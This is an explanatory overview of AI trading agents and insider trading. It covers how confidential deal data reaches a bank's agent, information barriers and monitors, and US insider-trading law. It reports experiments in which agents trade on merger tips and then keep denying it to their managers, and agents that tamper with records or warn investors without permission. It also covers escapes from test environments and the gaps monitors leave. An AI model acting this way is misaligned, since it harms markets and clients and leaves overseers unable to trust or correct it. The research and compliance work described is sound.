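In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited a software flaw to take about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They operated validators and placed trades as bait. According to the indictment, the bots arranged to buy the same tokens before the brothers' trades and sell them afterwards. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to get ready-made blocks through services called relays. A bug let the brothers see a block's contents early and replace the bait, so the bots ended up with tokens they could not resell at a profit.

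US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and three conspiracy offences involving wire fraud, money laundering and stolen property. The first trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both on November 16, 2026, according to the Reuters report *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, published in The Jerusalem Post.

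Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a false statement capable of influencing the victim's decision. The brothers had put false entries in a block header, the summary that identifies a block. But Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that these entries did not affect how the relay behaved. Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, quotes Clarke's description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the crypto platform Mango Markets in 2022. A judge overturned Eisenberg's convictions in 2025 for similar reasons.

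The acquittal is probably final, because the US Supreme Court held in United States v. Martin Linen Supply (1977) that the government cannot appeal this kind of acquittal after a jury deadlocks. But Clarke did not rule on whether the brothers had acted rightly or had committed crimes that prosecutors did not charge. Clarke also noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, so someone whose AI agent used a similar trick on a stock exchange could not rely on that argument.

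## How confidential information reaches an agent inside a firm

The bots on prediction markets and blockchains mostly trade on information that anyone can see. A bank also holds confidential information, and an AI agent working there may come across some of it without looking for it.

Suppose a bank is advising a company called Alder on buying its competitor Birch. Birch's shares trade at $40, and Alder intends to offer $52. The deal team calls the project Lantern. Elsewhere in the bank, an AI agent helps a portfolio manager invest clients' money. It can search documents, read the manager's email and place trades. Before Alder announces its offer, the agent buys 20,000 Birch shares. If the price rises to $52 on the announcement, the portfolio gains $240,000, and the bank's compliance staff will want to know whether the agent had seen anything about Lantern.

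Banks have long had this problem with human employees. Manabat notes in *Artificial Insider* that a 1999 US law let banks, insurers and securities firms combine, so one division may hold secrets that another must not use. Firms usually respond with an information barrier, a set of rules and systems that keeps confidential client information away from their traders. Deal staff sit apart from traders and keep their files in separate folders. Compliance staff list everyone who knows about a deal, and a portfolio manager who joins the list stops trading the shares involved. These measures rely on somebody noticing when a secret passes from one person to another.

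Manabat knew of no real case in which an AI system's misbehaviour had led to insider trading. Confidential information could reach an agent in at least six ways, whether or not the agent would act on it.

### Prompts and document searches

The simplest way is for someone to type it in. A banker on the Lantern deal might paste the offer price into the bank's AI assistant when asking it to check a valuation. Bankers learn not to discuss deals with traders, but they may not realize that typing into the assistant can also pass information on. Unless each user's files and history are kept separate, the portfolio team's agent may see the price during its next task. Compliance staff wouldn't know, because their list of those with inside information includes only people.

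Document search can give an agent confidential information even when no banker has been careless. The agent looks for passages relevant to its task and adds them to its context, the text a language model works from when it writes its next answer. *Securing the Agent* (2026), a paper from Red Hat AI, points out that these searches rank documents by relevance and not by who may read them. If the agent searches for recent estimates of Birch's value, the Lantern valuation may be the best match in the whole bank.

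Folder permissions are often too wide. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in such search systems, reports that many organisations may let employees open every stored document. This does limited damage when employees do the searching, because few browse folders unrelated to their work. But an agent that uses the portfolio manager's login can search everything the login opens, every time it gets a task.

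### Email, memory and other agents

Under an information barrier, a firm controls who receives a message and expects anyone who gets one by mistake to report it. The barrier also works better because busy people skim. An agent with access to an employee's mailbox, calendar and chat channels can read everything in them, and could infer that a bid is planned even if no message mentions one. For example, compliance might ask whether anyone on the desk owns shares in a company called Birch, the bank's Birch analyst might cancel a client call, and a takeover lawyer might book a meeting room. A person could draw the same conclusion, but would have to read and remember all three messages.

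Many agents save notes for later sessions, and a note may keep a conclusion drawn from confidential information without recording its source. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads an altered headline about the chipmaker Nvidia and saves a note that the company has good prospects. Over the next few days, the agent relies on that note to buy 3,000 shares in two orders. An agent that read a Lantern memo could save the same kind of note about Birch. Compliance can ask a banker when and how they learned of a deal, but the agent's note may not record either. The note would also remain if the bank corrected the folder permissions the next day.

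Agents can also pass information to each other. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent is allowed to read a deal room, where a bank keeps a deal's documents, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The barrier fails only if something the first agent read reaches the second agent's message. Each person who passes a secret along has a chance to recognise it and refuse, but agents routinely exchange summaries, so the Lantern agent might answer a harmless question about promising sectors with "packaging, especially Birch".

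The last route is through tools the bank has not approved. A banker might paste the Lantern memo into a personal chatbot account to shorten it, then circulate the summary without the code name, and the portfolio agent could find that summary. The barrier covers only systems the bank controls, so the bank has no record of the banker pasting the memo. Manabat cites an IBM-sponsored survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI at work but only 22% relied exclusively on their employer's tools. In other research, 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools. Banks monitor their staff more closely than most employers do, so bank staff may do this less often.

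### Why an agent can't simply disregard a secret

When a portfolio manager learns of a bid by accident, the bank takes the manager off the decision rather than asking them to forget the bid. With an agent, the bank may think it enough to add an instruction to disregard anything about Lantern.

Telling an agent to ignore confidential information in its context is unlikely to work reliably, because the model computes its answer from the whole context. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that when a question came with an irrelevant sentence, material from that sentence could still reach the point in the computation where the model predicts its answer, alongside the information that supported the right answer. Ren and colleagues describe a related failure in which a model reading earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk, even when told to ignore later knowledge. That knowledge came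 from the model's training, not its context, so the comparison is only indirect.

Asking the agent whether it used the memo doesn't settle the matter either, because a denial is weak evidence even from an agent with no tendency to deceive. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models general-knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged this 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for words whose removal changes a model's output even though the model judges that it would not.

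An agent is easier to deal with than a person in one respect, because the bank can delete the session and start a clean copy. But the bank still owns 20,000 Birch shares, and it has to find everything the agent derived from the memo, including saved notes, summaries, messages to other agents and any trading code.

### Rerunning the decision without the memo

The bank can run an experiment on an agent that it could never run on a portfolio manager.

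1. Restore the agent's context, tools and market data to their state before the decision.
2. Delete the Lantern memo and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the agent several times and count how often it still buys Birch.

Zhou and colleagues rerun the model four times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer at most once, and as having no influence if it does so three or four times. They don't score cases where it does so twice.

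Four reruns are too few for a serious investigation. Suppose the agent would buy Birch half the time without the memo. It would then buy at most once in 31% of such tests and at least three times in another 31%, so the verdict would depend largely on luck. A better design would use many more runs, and would also repeat the decision with the memo still in place. If the agent bought in 90 of 100 runs with the memo and in 30 of 100 without it, then:

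share of purchases due to the memo = (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 ≈ 67%

The 67% figure assumes that the memo never deters the agent from buying. It is a probability for the disputed trade, so an investigator who wanted a yes or no answer would have to decide how to act on it.

The result also depends on where the test starts. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their context, changes only what the model sees at a single decision, because rerunning a whole task takes a lot of computation and later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. But if the agent read the memo on Monday, wrote a note about Birch on Tuesday and bought on Wednesday, deleting the memo from Wednesday's context leaves the note in place. The method in *Bridge Evidence* (2026) suits this case better, because it deletes one document from a search result and replays everything from that step onward. The bank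 would have to replay the task from Monday, and do so repeatedly to average out the unrelated differences.

Even a careful test can clear an agent wrongly. If a chat message also contained the offer price, deleting the memo might not change the agent's order, even though the agent relied on the secret. Investigators therefore have to find and remove every copy. Zhou and colleagues also warn that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. Their questions had short answers, whereas an order has a size and a time, which the memo could change even if the agent would have bought anyway. For example, the agent might have bought 5,000 Birch shares without the memo, but 20,000 after reading it.

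The test can also wrongly implicate the agent. Removing a long document changes the model's input in ways unrelated to the secret, so some runs should replace the memo with an innocuous one of the same length. The bank may also be unable to restore the original conditions. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update the models they host, and that agents don't reliably repeat a decision even on identical inputs. They list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need. Of these, identical-input replay is the one reported least often in the studies they surveyed.

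### Controls and their weak points

It is safer to keep the memo out of the agent's context. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in large companies, would have the search system check whether a given user, agent or workflow may use a document for a given purpose. The portfolio agent could then open only what it needs to manage the portfolio, rather than everything its manager can open.

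The timing of the permission check makes a large difference to how much leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, describes a common design that fetches the best matches first and checks permissions afterwards. In one study, this design still exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of basic queries. Another study enforced permissions inside the database and cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The two studies used different set-ups, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but enforcing permissions in the database means the model never receives documents the user isn't allowed to see.

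Database rules work only if someone has labelled the documents correctly. Software that infers what is confidential from the text is less dependable. The survey cites a company filter that caught only 74.35% of what it should have when queries left out the project's name. A portfolio agent asking about Birch would have no reason to mention Lantern. *ARBITER* (2025), a permission filter run by a language model, made the right decision 85% of the time on test data, which is far too low for takeover secrets.

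Labels can also follow information after the agent has read it. *SPA* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's context takes on the labels of everything the agent reads, and software checks each later action against those labels. Once the agent had opened the Lantern memo, it could still write to the deal team but could no longer send orders. This restriction is the closest equivalent to taking a manager off a trade. However, one stray confidential email could stop the agent from trading anything, and staff might respond by loosening the labels.

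A bank can also run a separate agent on each side of the barrier, with its own login, memory and document collection. Manabat suggests separate licences for different teams or, if that is too cumbersome, for different levels of seniority. Licensing by seniority wouldn't help here, because a senior Lantern banker and a senior portfolio manager would share an agent. Separation also fails if both agents report to a third one that coordinates their work.

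A restricted list blocks trades without relying on the model. Compliance adds Birch to a list of shares that the firm may not trade, and the order system rejects every Birch order, whatever the agent has read. But the agent could still buy shares in another packaging company that might rise on the news. It may also infer that the bank is working on a deal if it could trade Birch on Monday but can't on Tuesday. Banks therefore often begin with a secret watch list, which lets orders through and alerts compliance. The portfolio might already hold the 20,000 shares by the time somebody reviews the alert.

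Manabat recommends human approval for every action an AI system selects. The person approving the Birch order would see the agent's stated reasons, which may leave out the memo. Showing the approver everything the agent had read would fix this but would also give them the inside information. A compliance officer who already knows about Lantern could review the order safely, but could not review every order if the agent sent thousands a day.

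Even complete logs help only after the event, and ordinary ones may not help much. An ordinary log might show that an agent opened a file at 9:02 and sent an order at 9:40, both with permission. Janssen argues that this can't establish whether information crossed the barrier. The log would also need to record which side of the barrier the file and the order belonged to, and whether anything in the order came from the file. Even then, it would miss what happens inside the model, summaries that no longer identify their sources, and text that a person retypes from one screen into another. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts reach better findings with more detailed logs, but has not reported results.

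Ren and colleagues found no study that records everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision. They also cite a test of methods for tracing failures in runs involving several agents. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. A fuller log would make failures easier to trace, but it would also contain the Lantern memo, so the bank would need an information barrier around the log.

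### What supervisors and banks did in 2026

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) in December. The report was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA advised firms to consider whether they need extra controls, such as access restrictions, tracking of agents' actions and limits on what agents may do, according to a summary by the consultancy iason.

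FINRA followed this in January with observations from its conversations with firms. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert warns that agents may exceed their authority or unintentionally disclose or misuse sensitive information, and that people may struggle to trace their reasoning. Ruppert lists trade-execution agents among the types that firms were beginning to explore. The document creates no new requirements, because FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. It also doesn't discuss information barriers, so it doesn't tell a bank whether its two agents may share a memory.

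US banking regulators left a larger gap in April, when they replaced their main guidance on model risk. Ren and colleagues note that the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI. In Britain, the Bank of England has worked with the government's AI Security Institute to monitor the tools available to agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a result of that work, examines 177,000 such tools. Such monitoring can help officials track what agents can do in general, but it wouldn't show what a particular bank's agent has read.

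*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a paper by researchers at Barclays, describes a monitor that examines a model's internal activity just before each step an agent takes. The monitor breaks this activity down into features that people can inspect, such as one associated with passwords. Simple classifiers then estimate whether the agent needs a tool and whether its next action is low, medium or high risk. High-risk actions include logging in to accounts and sending messages to outsiders.

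On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the monitor judged the level of risk correctly 90.3% of the time, only slightly better than the 88.8% it would have scored by always answering "low", since 876 of the 987 test actions were low-risk. It recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and wrongly flagged 20 others as high-risk. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models don't normally give their customers. It classifies the type of action, so it couldn't tell a Birch order based on the Lantern memo from one based on public accounts. In October, Mannix (2026) still described it as a research set-up in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*.

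Other banks have relied on simpler restrictions. According to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their agents in November because experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' unnamed sources said that banks were separating agents from critical systems, giving them fewer credentials, limiting how long they could work, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach.

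Narrower access should also keep some deal documents away from portfolio agents. But the banks designed these measures for agents that exceed their limits. The agent that bought Birch shares could have found the Lantern memo using only the access its bank had given it.

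## What agents do with inside information in experiments

To find out how often AI agents trade on inside information, researchers plant a tip in a simulated firm and record what the agent buys and what it tells its manager. This work began in 2023, when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated portfolio and a merger tip. Apollo found that under pressure the model traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager, as Manabat recounts.

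### Agents alone and in teams

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused Apollo's scenario to compare single agents with teams of three. The agent manages an investment firm's portfolio. Public analysis recommends holding shares in Linear Group, but a colleague tells the agent in confidence about a coming merger. The agent decides whether to trade and explains the decision to its manager. If it trades on the tip but doesn't mention it in the explanation, the manager asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand.

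In the teams, one agent gathers information, another proposes a strategy, and a third decides on the trade and reports to the manager. No prompt tells the agents to use the tip or to lie about it, although one set of instructions permits deception.

The experiment tested seven models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Each model was run 100 times under every combination of four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, for a total of 14,000 runs with single agents and another 14,000 with teams. Another language model classified the results, and a person who independently checked 700 runs agreed with its classification every time.

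| Outcome | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip (share of all runs) | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report (share of runs with such a trade) | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked (share of runs with a misleading report) | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three (share of all runs) | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Each of the two middle rows counts only the runs that reached the previous stage, so multiplying the first three rows gives the last one. For single agents, 0.354 × 0.908 × 0.965 = 0.310. This means 31% of all single agents denied the tip, not 96.5%, because almost two-thirds never traded on it and had nothing to hide. Teams denied the tip twice as often mainly because they traded on it about twice as often. Agents that made the trade were very likely to conceal the reason, with or without teammates.

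Onyame and colleagues conclude that coordination amplifies misconduct, but the division of labour could explain some of the increase. The information agent's job includes passing on relevant private signals, so the tip reaches the trading agent as part of a briefing and has probably already shaped another agent's recommendation. A single agent gets the same tip as an indiscreet message. The researchers also let teams built on one small Llama model hold an open discussion instead of working in sequence. When the firm faced closure, 78% of runs with discussion and 85% of runs in sequence ended in sustained denial, compared with 24% for a single agent. But the three jobs stayed the same, so this comparison can't separate the effect of coordination from that of the division of labour. A better test would use a team whose information agent was instructed to pass on only public facts.

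Agents may also copy misconduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of coding agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems, so it is unclear whether insider trading would spread in the same way.

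### Pressure and instructions

The share of runs in which agents traded on the tip varied with the pressure they faced:

| Pressure | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| The firm may close and delete the agent | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Regulators are watching closely | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| Regulators are unlikely to notice | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| The agent has already refused on ethical and legal grounds | 33.1% | 59.7% |
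| The agent has already refused for fear of punishment | 35.0% | 57.0% |

Close monitoring by regulators halved the rate for single agents but lowered it by only six percentage points for teams. If real teams of agents behaved similarly, a warning about surveillance would do little to deter them.

Earlier refusals also didn't reliably predict what agents did next. A third of single agents traded on the tip after the record showed them rejecting it on principle. The share was almost the same when the recorded refusal was based on fear. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's statement that it won't use a tip.

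The four sets of instructions were "ethical", neutral, profit-maximising and "ruthless". The ethical set told agents to act lawfully and refuse trades involving inside information. When the firm faced closure, single agents traded on the tip in 10% of runs with ethical instructions and 77% with ruthless ones. Teams did so in 91% of runs with ethical instructions and 96% with ruthless ones, so telling them to obey the law made almost no difference. Ethical instructions worked better under milder pressure. Across all five kinds of pressure, 37% of team runs with ethical instructions ended in sustained denial, compared with 83% with ruthless instructions.

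All seven models traded on the tip more often in teams, but the size of the increase varied widely. The rate rose from 27.2% to 78.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 48.3% to 56.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

### How much the wording matters

Trivial changes to the story can change these rates as much as a threat to close the firm. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, ran Apollo's scenario on seven models in 36 versions that kept the same dilemma, with 300 runs of each. Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in 43.0% of runs when the invented firm was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Three models never traded on the tip in some versions but did so in 70% to 88% of runs in others.

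*Chat Bankman-Fried*, a Bank of Italy study by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, reproduced the trading part of Apollo's experiment only after earlier attempts had failed. It did not test whether the models lied about the trades.

Apollo's published prompt may itself provoke the behaviour. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a follow-up from Henselmans and Prinzhorn's organisation, the Aithos Foundation, compared the original prompt with 200 rewritten versions of different lengths. Llama 3.3 broke the rules in more than 85% of runs with the original but only 1% with shorter versions. The model's training data may have included accounts of the experiment, from which it learned to imitate GPT-4's behaviour, even though Apollo had included a marker meant to keep the text out of training data. The cause remains unknown, and something else in the wording could have the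 same effect.

This matters for Onyame and colleagues' results because they reused the scenario and Llama 3.3 was one of their models. The 35.4% could be much higher or lower if the story were worded differently, so it is a poor estimate of how often agents in general would trade on a tip. The gap between single agents and teams is more reliable because both faced the same dilemma, but nobody appears to have tested whether rewording the story changes the gap.

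### A false report or an attempt to mislead

Onyame and colleagues describe the agents' denials as strategic deception, meaning that the agents deliberately created false beliefs to achieve a goal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a misleading report alone can't establish this. For example, a program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit or deny the trade. It would make the trade and deny it a quarter of the time, but it wouldn't choose the denial for its effect on the listener.

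Shkolnikov looked for such an effect in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In these tests the agent has already traded on the merger tip, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it knew beforehand. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can give a false answer even when it rates the true one as more likely. Shkolnikov therefore measured the probability of each answer before the model chose one:

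preference for hiding the tip = P(false answer) / (P(false answer) + P(true answer))

A model that gives the false answer a probability of 30% and the true answer 20% has a preference of 60%. Changes to the scenario moved this preference by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Change to the scenario | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Amy doesn't already know about the tip | +33 | +13 |
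| The agent's goal is to maximise returns, and hiding the tip protects the gains | +12 | +9 |
| The agent's goal is to maximise returns, and hiding the tip forfeits the gains | +3 | +4 |
| The instructions spell out how to hide the tip | +48 | +24 |

Both models were more inclined to hide the tip from Amy when she didn't know about it, even when hiding it earned nothing. This is the best evidence that they respond to whether a lie could work. But the size of the effect depended heavily on which answer admitted the tip. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" did, and only 8 for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when "no" did. A follow-up experiment on what Amy believed was inconclusive.

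The instruction to maximise returns made both models slightly more inclined to hide the tip even when hiding it cost money, whereas an agent that was really pursuing profit should have become more honest. The instruction could have made the models act like a stereotypical ruthless trader rather than work towards a goal. This evidence is weak because the models did not reliably pass checks of whether they understood what hiding the tip would cost.

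The last row compares instructions that spell out the tactic with instructions that supply only a goal and a reason to hide the tip. The large difference suggests that a model given only a motive is often less likely to adopt the tactic than a model told what the tactic is. But models can hide a tip without being told how. Onyame and colleagues supplied no cover story, and their agents still hid the tip after about nine in ten trades.

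Shkolnikov answers that the role and the pressure still came from the experimenters, and that the models could have learned the tactic from their training data. The coin example is less of a problem for the team experiment, since chance alone wouldn't produce denials in 99.8% of follow-up questions, but a strong habit learned from stories about insider traders could. Neither experiment can show whether a goal of deceiving people originated in the model.

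A false report harms a bank whatever its cause, but the cause affects which remedies might work. If agents lie less to people who already know the facts, then before asking about a trade, a manager could tell the agent that compliance has its complete records. If the role agents are given leads them to lie, the bank could start by removing the language that makes the agent sound like a trader desperate to save the firm.

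### Training agents to be honest

Onyame and colleagues also tried to train away the dishonesty, using 10,000 general examples of honest behaviour in which a model discloses a harmful instruction or admits to an earlier lie. None of the examples involved insider trading.

This training cut the share of runs that ended in sustained denial from 31% to 16% for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams. Trading on the tip also fell, from 35% to 24% for single agents and from 68% to 37% for teams, although the examples taught honesty rather than financial law. Perhaps a model is less likely to trade on a tip if it expects to tell the truth about the trade afterward.

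A second stage, which completes a method called PACT, uses a smaller honesty-trained model as a teacher. The larger model, the student, writes its own answers to further honesty questions. At each word, training compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next word *w*:

loss = Σ P_student(*w*) · ln[P_student(*w*) / P_teacher(*w*)]

Suppose a user asks the student whether it lied earlier, and the true answer is "yes". If the student gives "no" a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 10%, the loss is 0.8 · ln 8 + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If the student's probability of "no" falls to 20%, the loss drops to about 0.04. The student therefore learns to avoid words to which the teacher gives a low probability. It practises on sentences it would write itself, whereas ordinary training uses finished examples.

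After PACT, sustained denial fell to 6% for single agents and 15% for teams. More data alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because nearly doubling the number of ordinary training examples in a test on the smallest Llama model reduced misconduct by only one or two points. PACT reduced the models' general ability only slightly, by at most about three points on tests of mathematics and knowledge.

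PACT honesty training worked best on teams with ethical instructions facing closure, where sustained denial fell from 80% to 3%. It was much less effective when the instructions stressed profit. Those teams traded on the tip in 98% of runs before training and 62% afterwards. The share of these trades that ended in sustained denial fell from about 94% to 58%, so questioning the teams became more useful.

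The improvement over ordinary honesty training was also uneven. Sustained denial rose slightly for teams using one DeepSeek model, from 10.8% to 11.7%. Repeating the test with larger models and a scenario that can't have appeared in their training data would be useful.

### What is known about leading models

No AI developer appears to have published how often a leading 2026 model trades on an inside tip. The most direct evidence comes from Henselmans and Prinzhorn's 2025 tests, in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on one. Each model had about 10,800 chances across 36 versions of the scenario, so its true rate in those versions is probably below 0.03%. The result is much weaker evidence about scenarios that were not tested.

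Researchers have tested newer models in simulations of other financial misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on the laptop of a founder who is closing a startup. The founder has moved $35,000 to a personal account and asks the agent to tidy the company's records in ways that would hide the transfer from investors.

DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 of its runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. With so few runs, GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%. The researchers also searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mostly against two models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the models.

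Rivasseau and Fung (2026) found in *I must delete the evidence* that most of the 16 recent models they tested suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits, while some resisted.

In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, a user asked for the cover-up, whereas nobody asked the agents in the insider-trading simulations to use the tip. A model might therefore behave well in one situation and badly in the other. GPT-5.5 also sometimes went too far in acting against suspected misconduct. In one run, it warned investors from the founder's laptop without permission. A bank's agent that reacted this way could send confidential deal details to outsiders.

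Developers' reports provide broader but less specific evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when users ask an agent to help commit fraud. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's detailed report on its tests, cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, though it behaved deceptively less often than the older model o3. Apollo also examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its July 2026 release and, according to its *Scheming research*, found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. None of these findings shows how a model would handle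 a merger tip.

### From the simulation to a real market

Several features of the simulations probably exaggerate the risk. Manabat points out that the experimenters designed them to produce misconduct and that it still occurred inconsistently. The agent receives a tip that would bring a large profit just when the firm badly needs one, and no compliance system blocks the trade. The models in the team experiment, such as Llama 3.1 from 2024, were also old by late 2026. But some banks may still use downloadable models because they can run them without sending confidential data to an outside company.

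Other features of the simulations could make real agents look safer than they are. In Apollo's scenario, the colleague calls the tip inside information and warns that management would object to its use. An agent at a real bank might infer a planned takeover from scattered messages. A model that always refuses to trade on a clearly labelled tip could still trade on such clues because it doesn't recognise them as inside information. The simulations also test one decision at a time, while a working agent might make thousands, so even a low failure rate could produce some illegal trades.

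Awareness of being tested could push the results either way. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might treat the situation as fiction and play the crooked trader. Invented company names and a well-known plot make either reaction more likely. The lack of real money may matter less than it would with human subjects, since an agent wouldn't risk losing a salary or going to prison in a real market either.

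A more realistic experiment could give an agent months of ordinary portfolio work with a simulated order system and hide a few ambiguous clues about a deal among thousands of routine documents. Researchers could compare its trades with those of an identical agent that was not given the clues. This would test whether the agent uses inside information when the tip is not the focus of the scenario.

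As of May 2026, Manabat knew of no case outside simulations of insider trading by a misbehaving AI system. The law firm Gesmer noted that the SEC had not yet brought a case over an AI system trained on inside information and then used to trade. This is only weak reassurance while so few firms let agents trade on their own. A firm that discovered such a trade might also prefer to settle quietly.

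## Who is liable under US law when an agent trades

If a bank's agent bought shares on a merger tip, as agents did in these experiments, US authorities would have to apply law that courts developed for people. Manabat found no federal statute or SEC rule on insider trading by AI systems. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. The proposal was broad enough to cover both language models and Microsoft Excel.

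Nobody can imprison a program, and American agency law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court therefore has to find a human being or a company that committed the offence. How hard that is depends on the facts, so it helps to have three test cases in mind:

- **Case A:** An agent reads a company's published announcement and trades on it before anyone else.
- **Case B:** An agent guesses the web address of an unreleased earnings report, downloads it and trades.
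- **Case C:** A bank's agent can open deal files and buys shares in the takeover target Birch, while nobody on the trading side knows about the bid.

### An offence built on fraud

Congress has never defined insider trading. The SEC and prosecutors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote in 1942 under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. It forbids any "person" to use a scheme to defraud, make a misleading statement or engage in a deceptive practice in connection with buying or selling a security. The rule doesn't mention inside information, but courts reasoned that some people commit fraud by trading without disclosing what they know, because they have a duty either to disclose it or not to trade. A trader who has no such duty doesn't deceive anyone merely by knowing more than others.

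### Material and nonpublic

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that when an event may never happen, courts should weigh its probability against its size. Alder's planned offer is $12 above Birch's $40 share price. Even if the deal had only a 30% chance of happening, the news would be worth 0.3 × $12 = $3.60 a share, or 9% of the price, so it would almost certainly be material. The test is the same whether a person or an agent placed the order, because it concerns investors in general.

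An agent can make it harder to identify the information behind a trade, though. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, analysts may lawfully combine public facts with minor nonpublic details, even if the result is valuable. A bank's agent could infer the bid from a compliance question, a cancelled call and a lawyer's room booking, none of which is material by itself. The bank could invoke the mosaic theory, but a court might well object that every piece came from a client's confidential deal.

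Information stays nonpublic until it has had time to reach investors, and an agent can trade well before then. In 1964 a director of the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur ordered shares after the company told reporters about a huge ore discovery, about half an hour before the main financial newswire carried the story. A federal appeals court held in 1968 that the director had ordered too soon. This waiting requirement applies only to people who owe shareholders a duty, so it would restrict a company's own trading agent but not an outsider's.

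### A breached duty

Having nonpublic information does not by itself create a duty not to trade on it. The Supreme Court established this in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), as *SEC v. Dorozhko* (Cabranes, 2009) explains. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer and traded on information in takeover documents the firm handled. The Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the shareholders he traded with.

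United States v. O'Hagan (1997) added a second kind of duty, owed to the source of the information. James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client was planning a takeover. He did no work on the deal but bought securities in the target and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but he deceived the firm and its client by secretly using their information. Under this "misappropriation" theory, the fraud is the failure to disclose. If O'Hagan had told the firm and its client about the planned trades, they could still have sued him for disloyalty, but there would have been no securities fraud.

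An AI agent owes no duties itself, so a court must look at those of its user. Rule 10b5-2, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), lists relationships that create a duty of trust, including any formed by an agreement to keep information confidential. Almost every state has adopted a uniform law that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed its terms. An agent that clicks "I agree" on a confidentiality notice could therefore create a duty for a user who has never seen the notice.

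### Tips and personal benefit

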